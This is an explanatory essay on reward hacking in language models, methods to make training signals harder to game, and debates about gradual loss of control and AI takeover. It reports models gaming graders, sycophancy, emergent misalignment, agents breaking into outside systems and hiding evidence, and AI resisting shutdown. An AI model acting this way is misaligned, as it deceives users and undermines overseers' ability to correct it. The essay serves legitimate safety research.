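The effect grew clearly across checkpoints on short programming problems and in the test with the promise. The growth was smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on tasks that involved a moral dilemma. The model may seek reward less in those settings, or it may not have recalled the documents. A result of zero on any new model would be ambiguous in the same way. All the evidence about growth during training comes from a single run.

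Another objection is that some of the invented facts are odd, and a model might follow whichever account is more believable. For example, it is easier to believe that a grader has a quirk about quotation marks than that company executives care about them. The researchers accept that such differences could distort the size of a gap, but reply that they cannot explain why the gap grew between checkpoints that had been trained on the same documents.

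The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both adjust to what they believe the grader rewards. The difference would appear once graders no longer had power over the model, since the second kind would then have no reason to pursue reward.

The results also do not refute the view that reward mainly builds habits. The late checkpoint completed its task when it broke its promise, so it did not have to choose between the task and the reward. The style tests come closer to refuting this view, because single quotation marks do not help with the task. But a model could have learned a habit of looking for whatever a grader might check and supplying it, which would produce a large gap even if reward were not the model's main goal.

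Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion as the documents. Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity in Claude Fable 5 that represents the grader. Weakening this pattern changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the pattern was partly responsible for both. The changes mostly affected style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

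The contrastive method may not work for long. The researchers expect that more capable models could notice that a belief is false or planted, and current models might learn to do so with training.

### Does reward hacking lead to broader misbehaviour?

Training a model on a hack can do more than strengthen that hack. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can lead to misaligned behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

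Højmark and colleagues suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. Instructions that permit the shortcut during training partly prevent the spread, which fits this explanation because they bring what people ask for closer to what they reward. But the result would fit another explanation equally well. A model that breaks the rules in one setting may learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, and apply this elsewhere without any interest in graders. If the first explanation is right, misbehaviour should follow the model's beliefs about what a grader rewards, as the broken promises did, whereas under the second it should continue even when the model believes that graders reward honesty.

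The results from the Redwood models do not show which of these explanations is correct. The models became more responsive to graders in harmless choices of style, but the experiment did not test whether they had also become more willing to deceive or harm anyone.

Reward hacking can also be limited to one setting. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an Anthropic model that pursued reward hacks when programming but behaved as intended in ordinary chat. A company that tested such a model only in conversation would miss the reward hacking.

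## How can a training signal be made harder to game?

Developers can limit how strongly training optimises a score, correct the score, give graders better information, or change what a model learns from the score. Researchers have tried all four, mostly on small models, with a larger reward model or a set of known answers standing in for the intended goal.

### Limiting the pressure

The oldest remedies are the KL penalty and early stopping, which ends training before results get worse. Both keep the policy near its starting point, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

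KL penalties and early stopping both depend on choosing the right limit. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and judged the results with a much larger "gold" reward model. With a penalty of 0.01, the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell. A penalty of 0.001 was too weak to prevent a collapse. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the fall, but the reward does not show where the peak is. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, write that early stopping leaves the grader's weakness in place.

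A strict limit also blocks useful changes. Ackermann and colleagues therefore propose gradient regularisation, which lets the policy move far from its start but steers it away from places where the reward changes abruptly. Training maximises

average reward − γ × (steepness)²

Steepness is the length of the gradient, which measures how fast the average reward changes as the model's parameters change. The size of the penalty is set by γ. The penalty is based on the idea that true quality rarely changes sharply between two nearly identical replies. If adding a few brackets turns a low score into a high one, the high score is probably a mistake.

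The researchers tested this on chat, where a language model compared the replies with reference replies, and on school mathematics, where a language model graded the answers.

| Training | Chat: replies preferred to the reference | Mathematics: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% |

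When trained on the mathematics problems without a penalty, the model lost almost all its accuracy, even though the grader had access to the correct answers. Models learned to confuse the grader by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags.

Gradient regularisation helps only with errors that form sharp peaks. If raters reward every polite promise of a refund, however the assistant words it, the error forms a broad plateau, and the method could steer training towards it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not see it in their experiments.

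Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead prepare for the worst. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* across the starting policy's behaviour, and train a policy to do well under the least favourable true reward that fits this assumption. They proved that the true reward then improves by at least

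*r* × *P* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *P*²)

Here *P* is the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the starting policy's reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *D* is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far behaviour has moved. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and *P* is 1. If *D* is 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. If *D* is 5, the formula gives 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the new policy may be worse than the starting policy.

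On five simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic policy, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that simply penalised divergence, as expected, since it trains for the worst case. On the true reward, it was only competitive. Developers also have to choose *r* without knowing the true reward, and a value that is too low makes the policy overcautious. The value that worked best ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to find it.

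### Correcting the score

If developers know which bias they are worried about, they can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest correction that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy. Let *A* be 1 if a reply endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. They require that

average of *A* under the trained policy ≤ average of *A* under the starting policy

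Among all policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. Developers can get this policy by running ordinary RLHF with the reward *r* − λ*A*, where

λ = max(0, ln(*m*₁/*m*₀) / β)

As in the reweighting formula, β is the optimisation pressure and each reply has weight e^(β × reward). The average weight is *m*₁ for endorsing replies and *m*₀ for correcting replies.

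In the earlier example where a few of the support assistant's corrections scored far above everything else, ordinary training at β = 1 raised the endorsement rate from 30% to 37%. A penalty of 0.33 keeps it at 30%. At β = 2, the best corrections already outweigh the endorsements, so the penalty is zero.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. Their best-of-N experiment tested only whether reward gaps predict the direction of change. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

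In practice, the penalty prevents an increase but does not reduce the original 30%, and it can be applied only where someone knows that the user's belief is false. It also needs a detector for agreement, and agreement is often implicit. A model trained with the penalty could learn to endorse false beliefs in ways that the detector misses.

When developers don't know the bias in advance, they can average the scores of an ensemble of several reward models. Suppose each model makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and all of them overrate polite false promises by 1 point. Averaging four models halves the independent error and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.1, but the shared error stays at 1 point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, training on it comes to resemble training on its members' average reward,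 including any bias they share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. The ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, a model solving school mathematics problems was rewarded according to how confidently it answered "yes" when asked whether its own solution was correct. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as it learned to write phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three other models as graders did not prevent the collapse, because the same tricks worked on most of them.

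An ensemble can also show where a score is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gave rewards less weight when an ensemble's value estimates or the human ratings disagreed. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but in simple simulated environments with artificial annotators. The method assumes that scores are most wrong where disagreement is greatest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that this can fail because disagreement reveals the errors of individual judges but not an error they all share. If every reward model gives a high score to the false promise of a refund, the ensemble will show little disagreement.

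Ono and colleagues estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. For each reply, they calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change before a reply that scores above average fell below it, or the reverse. Call this distance Δ. Training then multiplies the reply's influence by

1 − ε/Δ

where ε is a threshold. If ε is 0.5, a reply with a distance of 2 keeps 75% of its influence. One with a distance of 0.25 gets a weight of −1, so training pushes in the opposite direction.

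In the summarising task, the gold model scored the method's summaries above human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% for training with only a KL penalty and 6% for an ensemble of three smaller reward models. With a different model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method did no better than the KL penalty alone. The method still needs a KL penalty, and it can't detect when a reward model is confidently wrong.

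### Giving graders better information

A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed raters the consequences before asking for a rating. In their main setting, a chatbot advised customers who were choosing between three products without seeing all the product details. After each conversation, a language model simulated what the customer would buy and whether the product met their needs. The same model then played the customer and rated the chatbot given this outcome.

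Even with an imperfect simulation, the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, as long as its replies cannot affect how the simulated product performs.

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, each with a requirement such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The table also gives the participants' scores, which are 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

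| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that relied on them would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot, although customers who used it did much better. This is good evidence for delayed ratings where outcomes are simple, as they were here, since the simulation could look up whether a product had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may fail for decisions with long chains of consequences.

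Developers can avoid this problem by using real outcomes, if they can wait for them. The support company could delay its ratings for two weeks, until the payment records show whether a refund went out. AI tools could help by placing the relevant record next to each transcript. A tool that instead recommends the better reply adds another judgment, which may repeat the raters' mistakes.

Checking a small sample of a model's outputs may be enough to make gaming unprofitable. Rentschler and Roberts gave their model the correct answer in some of the cases where it graded itself. With answers in 10% of cases, accuracy remained stable through long training, and with answers in 1% it fell only slightly. The scoring rule may help explain why so few answers were needed. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the grader gave to "yes", so a trick that raised this probability from 90% to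 99% increased the reward by only 0.1. If the grader had the correct answer and cut the probability to one in a million, the reward fell by almost 14. A support company could similarly check one refund in a hundred and penalise false promises heavily, though customers' problems seldom have answers as clear as those in school mathematics.

### Changing what the model learns from the same score

Better information is sometimes too expensive to collect. Two papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, propose leaving the flawed training data alone and changing the instructions instead (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025; Tan and colleagues, 2025). If the data contains programs that cheat to pass the visible test, developers add an instruction during training to write programs that pass only that test, then remove it when people use the model.

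The instruction to cheat changes what the examples teach. Without it, a model learns to cheat when someone asks for a working program, rather than only on request, which it was already inclined to do. Tan and colleagues suggest that adding the instruction therefore leaves less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

Wichers and colleagues found that the method reduced cheating, sycophancy, toxic language and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, while the models still largely learned the intended skills. Instructions that strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked best. But small changes in wording could have a large effect. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy far more than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

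Those experiments used training by imitation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tried the method in reinforcement learning, on number puzzles where the model could rewrite the program that checked its answers. When an instruction pointed out this loophole, two models exploited it in nearly 100% of training attempts. They almost never did so once the researchers removed the instruction. But a model that cheats on nearly every problem gets little practice at solving them.

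*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites evidence that inoculation protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted trait at all, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.

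Inoculation can also hide bad behaviour from tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and be truthful and helpful about everything else. When asked unrelated questions with the instruction still in place, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% when trained on its own. In several experiments, harmless instructions with similar wording, or even the opposite meaning, also triggered misbehaviour.

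An inoculated support assistant might therefore pass every ordinary test and still make false promises when a customer's message resembles the training instructions. Dubiński and colleagues ran small experiments using imitation, not reinforcement learning. Training on the model's own answers and including its written reasoning, as Anthropic does, generally reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Mixing in good examples, or adding them afterwards, also left misbehaviour that appeared only in contexts resembling the bad data.

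*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels the training data with the strength of the evaluation behind each score. This is meant to teach a model how weak and strong evaluation differ, and to make it behave as strong evaluation would require. So far the evidence comes from two deliberately small experiments.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to make good behaviour generalise, as bad behaviour sometimes does. They wrote realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare under pressure, and added a small amount of this material to ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a comparison model trained with the same amount of computing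 power.

Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour on other subjects, and training without any health or science conversations improved answers about health. The model was harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, but still followed helpful instructions. It was also more resistant to later training on bad medical advice, although the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the traits may not explain the whole difference.

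The count of 44 tests does not show how large the gains were or what the model learned. A model that had come to care about honesty would improve on these tests, but so might one that had learned that graders reward honesty. Changing the model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, could help to tell the two apart.

### Does a remedy close the gap or move it?

If a remedy adds a new measure to the training signal, the model can learn to game that measure too. Google reported in October 2026 that an accidental penalty on shortcuts in a model's written reasoning made openly mentioned shortcuts rarer, while unmentioned ones became more common. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered out false booking confirmations, their model learned to talk users out of booking.

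Some remedies bring the score closer to the goal by adding information about the goal. Raters could see from the simulated purchases whether the product was suitable, and the grader could check the mathematics against known answers. KL penalties, gradient regularisation and ensembles use only the judgements developers already have. They can limit how far a model learns to exploit those judgements, but if no rater has seen the payment records, they cannot reveal that the refund never went out. Inoculation leaves the score unchanged and is meant only to stop a model from carrying what it learned into other situations.

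Published results may also make remedies look easier to use than they are. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method they compared using the gold model's scores. This makes the comparison fair, but a company has no gold model and needs other evidence about the goal to choose its settings.

This is a reason to keep some measures out of both training and the choice between versions. Suppose the support company has 20 versions of its assistant, each of which solves 70% of problems. It phones 500 customers of each version a month later and picks the version with the best result. The winner will appear to solve about 74% by chance alone. Phoning a new sample would correct this error, but the company needs a different kind of measure to correct errors from customers who wrongly believe their problem is solved.

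If a measure is held back, the assistant cannot learn from it. That could be a real loss, since Rentschler and Roberts's results suggest that even a few reliable checks can improve training a great deal. The company could use payment records in the reward and reserve the phone calls for auditing. If the records improved while customers still said they had no money, it would know that something was wrong with the records or with how the assistant was using them. But if it then kept adjusting the training until the calls improved too, it would be selecting for good results on the calls and would need another way to check.

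## Could optimising what we can measure do lasting damage to a society?

When a trained system exploits a bad measure, people can change the measure. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Facebook stopped ranking posts mainly by time spent. Lasting damage would require such corrections to stop working. Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), described how that might happen. Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with one powerful system taking everyone by surprise. Part I of the post describes a slow loss of control instead, in five steps:

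1. Some goals are easier to measure than others, which makes them easier to pursue.
2. Machine learning widens this difference, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well.
3. For a while people correct bad proxies by noticing problems, improving the measures and banning particular abuses.
4. As the world becomes more complicated, unaided human reasoning can no longer manage the corrections, so people leave them to systems that also learn from measured results.
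5. People lose the ability to steer their society, without any one moment at which most of them agree that something has gone wrong.

Many people would get richer while this happened, and informed observers would disagree about whether things were going well. A country that stopped using such systems would fall behind economically and militarily.

### Reported crime and actual safety

Christiano illustrates the first step with pairs of goals. It is easier to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than to help him work out whether she deserves his vote, because a persuader can try many messages and see which ones work. It is also easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well.

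Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them. The table shows three policies with made-up effects.

| Policy | Burglaries | Share reported | Recorded burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Better street lighting | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Longer crime report forms | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Officers who get to know residents | 900 | 75% | 675 |

A system rewarded for reducing recorded burglaries would choose the longer forms, even though they prevent no crime, and reject the friendlier officers, even though they prevent as many burglaries as the lighting does. Real crime figures also depend on how willing people are to report crime. Community policing, in which officers work closely with residents, makes people more willing to call the police, and estimates that adjust for the extra calls show significant reductions in crime.

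Police forces also distort measures, even where no AI is involved. In a model by the political scientist Laurel Eckhouse, monitoring officers by numbers leads even public-spirited ones to concentrate on work that does not serve the public. Manipulation is hard to detect because researchers see only the altered figures. To look for it, Eckhouse used the fact that American police departments can reclassify rapes, but not other violent crimes, as "unfounded", meaning they have concluded the crime did not occur.

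Critics disagree with Christiano about whether AI will widen such gaps and whether people will be able to close them, but few dispute that the gaps exist.

### Does machine learning favour what is easy to measure?

In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the forum user grue_slinky asks why ease of measurement should matter more than the other limits of machine learning, such as its need for large amounts of data. GDP is easy to measure, but a country has at most a few hundred GDP figures, far too few to train a large model. Machine learning might therefore speed up work on individual markets more than work on whole economies, and someone could write an equally alarming story about that.

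One reply is that the other limits should shrink as the technology improves, but getting a system to do what people mean, not just what they measure, may remain hard. Christiano accepts that AI need not favour easily measured goals. His claim is about current methods, which involve trying many things and doing more of whatever works.

Those methods have changed since 2019. AI graders can now apply written criteria for qualities that simple counts miss, so systems can be trained on more goals. But a grader still needs evidence, and for many important goals the evidence comes late or not at all. A town can count this month's burglary reports, but it would need years to learn whether a policing policy had made residents more trusting and less likely to turn to crime.

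### Would people notice and correct the failures?

Grue_slinky's main objection is that people tend to notice when a new method produces nonsense. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient way to solve a large class of optimisation problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he chose a sensible diet himself. People likewise learned which problems computers could solve, and they kept caring about love and justice even though computers could not calculate them.

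Dantzig could see that a diet with 500 gallons of vinegar was wrong and reject it before following it. A system that ranks posts or sets prices acts before anyone checks its decisions, and its mistakes are less obvious. Defenders of Christiano's argument also say that it applies only once AI runs most of the economy, which has no precedent. This answers the historical objection but makes the argument harder to test now.

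Grue_slinky also saw no particular evidence in 2019 that Part I had begun, although machine learning was already in wide use. That objection is weaker now that researchers have measured harms from training for engagement and sales. But those harms were mostly modest, and companies responded to some of them. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from people's feedback.

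Such changes show that a company can replace a bad proxy in a system that billions of people use. They do not refute Christiano's argument, because he expected corrections to work for a while. The argument therefore depends on its fourth step, in which the corrections also come to rely on measured results.

Facebook is a partial example. Mark Zuckerberg resisted extending a fix for divisive posts because it might lower the count of meaningful social interactions, so concern for the faulty measure partly determined whether the company would repair it. Staff understood the problem and proposed a solution, but the company was unwilling to extend it. Christiano's fourth step is worse because people can no longer understand the problem well enough to fix it.

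Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives a reason to expect this. It argues that the most likely dangerous scenarios take place in a world where "very few humans" understand the most important fields. People would then have to ask AI systems whether a repair had worked. Suppose the support company can no longer follow its assistant's work, so it buys an AI auditor and trains it on how useful managers find its reports. The auditor may learn to write reassuring reports for the same reason the assistant learned to write reassuring replies. A second auditor trained the same way would not solve the problem.

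AI could also make correction easier, because it could help people reason better and because checking a proposed repair is often simpler than inventing one. Christiano has acknowledged that a system learning to falsify its sensors would probably leave signs that a weaker AI could recognise, and has expected this defence to hold until quite late. The outcome therefore depends on whether people can keep some checks that do not rely on the systems they are checking. In the town, interviewers could ask a random sample of residents whether anyone had burgled them, as long as the police did not choose the sample or train their own systems on the answers.

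### What would make the damage hard to reverse?

Sam Clarke points out in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* that Part I of Christiano's post does not describe AI systems causing human extinction. The bad state it describes would threaten humanity's whole future only if it became permanent, and the post does not explain in detail why it would. Clarke proposes five mechanisms that could make it permanent and compares them with historical cases.

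| Mechanism | How it could work with AI | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whoever gives up a profitable system with a bad proxy falls behind | Individual Māori chiefs needed European guns, whatever the effect on Māori as a whole |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems block reform | Influential interests have delayed action on climate change |
| Ambiguity | The easily measured figures keep rising, so people cannot agree that anything is wrong | Trade with the British at first made Māori better off |
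| Dependency | Society can no longer function without the systems | Farming peoples lost the skills of hunting and gathering |
| Opposition | The systems themselves resist attempts to change them | The British in New Zealand turned to manipulation, confiscation and war |

The change to farming is the most interesting comparison, because it arguably made people's lives worse for a long time but nobody reversed it. Farming produced more food, so groups that went back to hunting would have been at a disadvantage, and eventually people would not have known how to go back.

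A commenter on a survey of AI threats replied that most of these mechanisms explain why AI might become permanent, but not why *bad* AI would. Dependence on a system does little lasting harm if people can still find and repair its faults. Banning social media would be very hard, but YouTube showed that adjusting a recommendation algorithm is not. On this view only the last mechanism could make the damage permanent, so the story would add nothing to the older worry about AI systems that seek power.

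Christiano largely agreed. In a later comment, he described catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking and said power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. Without it, he expected something closer to a missed opportunity, comparable to the failures of an education system.

This concession matters a lot if the question is whether humanity could lose control for ever, but less if it is whether damage could last for decades. Carbon emissions have continued for decades after scientists identified the harm, without any machine resisting reform. Even a small change can outlast its cause, as when people on X left the ranked feed but kept following the accounts they had found through it.

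The line between chasing a proxy and seeking power is also less clear than the objection suggests. Suppose a company trains one system to protect its revenue by writing to legislators, and another to stop customers from cancelling. Both would work against a law that made cancelling easier, because doing so would raise their scores. Christiano's original post describes millions of such systems collectively opposing reform, which they could do without any of them seeking power for its own sake. It is unclear whether they could defeat a determined government.

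People who take the story seriously also disagree about how bad the final state would be. Some imagine that everyone alive would have a pleasant life but no say over the long-term future. Others expect daily life to be worse than it is now. Clarke leaves the question open.

### Acemoglu: distorted intelligence

By 2026 the argument also covered events that had already happened. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames imperfect measures for a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. He argues that reinforcement learning relentlessly optimises measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores, and that this produces models that cheat, hide what they did, flatter users and give wrong answers with too much confidence.

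His main example is a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that such an attack was outside its intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic similarly attributed its own models' break-ins partly to a willingness to take "harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

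Acemoglu calls the underlying problem distorted intelligence. Companies repeatedly adjust one large model to score well at coding, law, mathematics and other tasks. He suspects that each adjustment adds an ability but may distort the model's behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined fields such as legal work. Until that happens, he says, the most advanced models will be like cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes.

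The first part of this diagnosis fits the results on o3's broken promises, and OpenAI's goblins are an example of effects that spread between tasks. But such effects can also be good, as when OpenAI trained a model on health conversations. Acemoglu says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure that his explanation is right.

His proposed remedies also need some qualification. Even a very simple measure, such as the share of closed tickets, can be very easy to game. A measure is harder to game when it depends on facts the system cannot easily fake, such as whether a refund reached the customer's bank, but checking those facts may make the measure more complicated. Confining a model to one field has a clearer benefit. Developers have fewer outcomes to think about, and a legal assistant without access to outside systems has fewer ways to cause harm.

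Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, objects that such walls would discourage experiments and leave them to a few organisations. Gans, also an economist, thinks most of the AI uses people now value would never have existed under such rules. He prefers to deal with problems as they appear, much as societies have learned to manage people's faults. This works only while mistakes can still be corrected, and Christiano's argument casts doubt on whether they can be.

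Gans also rejects the choice between superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and distorted intelligence, because a system could be both superintelligent and distorted. A system with a badly chosen goal becomes more dangerous as it gets better at pursuing that goal. Acemoglu instead expects a distorted model to become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it.

### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

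Christiano now expects events to move much faster than Part I suggested. In public lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the important decisions on Earth, while anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the American military. Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

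In an interview a few days later, Patel asked Christiano about the coming year (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Christiano thought the risk of takeover was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year on the current path at about one in three. He also doubted that companies and governments would notice in time if things started to go wrong.

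The forecast rests partly on a complaint about training that Acemoglu also makes. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosts the lectures, consider RLHF a temporary fix. It rewards models for high scores, not for helping people. Christiano's example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a person responsible for the software got in its way, the agent hid evidence and used a false identity to make the request look reasonable.

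The danger he described is closer to Part II of the 2019 post than to Part I. Part II concerns systems that seek influence, behave well while that serves them, and stop once people can no longer recover control. Christiano wrote then that faster progress would make this more likely to happen inside an AI company than gradually across society. A takeover within three years would therefore not confirm Part I's account of gradual harm from proxies.

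The 2026 lectures also gave a new reason why control might be hard to regain. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes the lecturer as saying that an AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not be able to tell whether AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. This resembles the ambiguity in Clarke's list, except that here an AI system would create it deliberately.

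### What has happened, and what would settle the disagreement

AI agents have broken into real systems, deceived people and carried on with actions they had recognised as outside their task. Experiments show that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes its grader rewards. Nobody has seen an AI system take control of a government or an economy, or seen a society lose the ability to correct its measures. The three-year risk is Christiano's judgement and does not come from a tested model. Acemoglu's expectation that better training and monitoring would be enough is also a forecast.

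The incidents so far give little reason to prefer one view over the other. An agent that lies to complete a task has learned to put the task's score above other people's interests, as Acemoglu says, but it has also shown that it will work around people who obstruct it, as Christiano fears.

| What to examine | Would favour Acemoglu | Would favour Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Better graders and closer monitoring | Misbehaviour keeps falling as models improve, even when they do not expect a check | Misbehaviour falls only where models expect a check |
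| Models limited to one field | They misbehave much less than equally capable general models | They misbehave about as often |
| The end of a task | Agents stop and give up their access | Agents keep access or copies of themselves that no task requires |
| Repairs | People continue to find and fix faults without much delay | Repairs increasingly depend on AI work that nobody can check |

Evidence on the first of these is getting harder to collect because AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they predict an evaluator wants, according to Gibbs's account of Christiano's talk.

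Part I predicts that the usual figures will look good, so testing it requires different evidence. It would be untestable if good and bad figures both counted as confirmation, but Christiano's argument also implies that the figures used in training should drift further from independent checks as AI takes over more of the work. It would be supported if recorded burglaries kept falling while interviewers found as many victims as before, and weakened if police records and interviews continued to agree for years in places where AI ran much of the policing.

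Three years without a takeover would not refute Christiano's forecast of a 50% risk. If someone starts out thinking the true risk is equally likely to be 50% or 1%, then after three years of rapid development and no takeover, they should still give the 50% figure a probability of about one third, because a 50% risk leaves a 50% chance of no takeover. If governments slowed development in the meantime, those years would not properly test the forecast.
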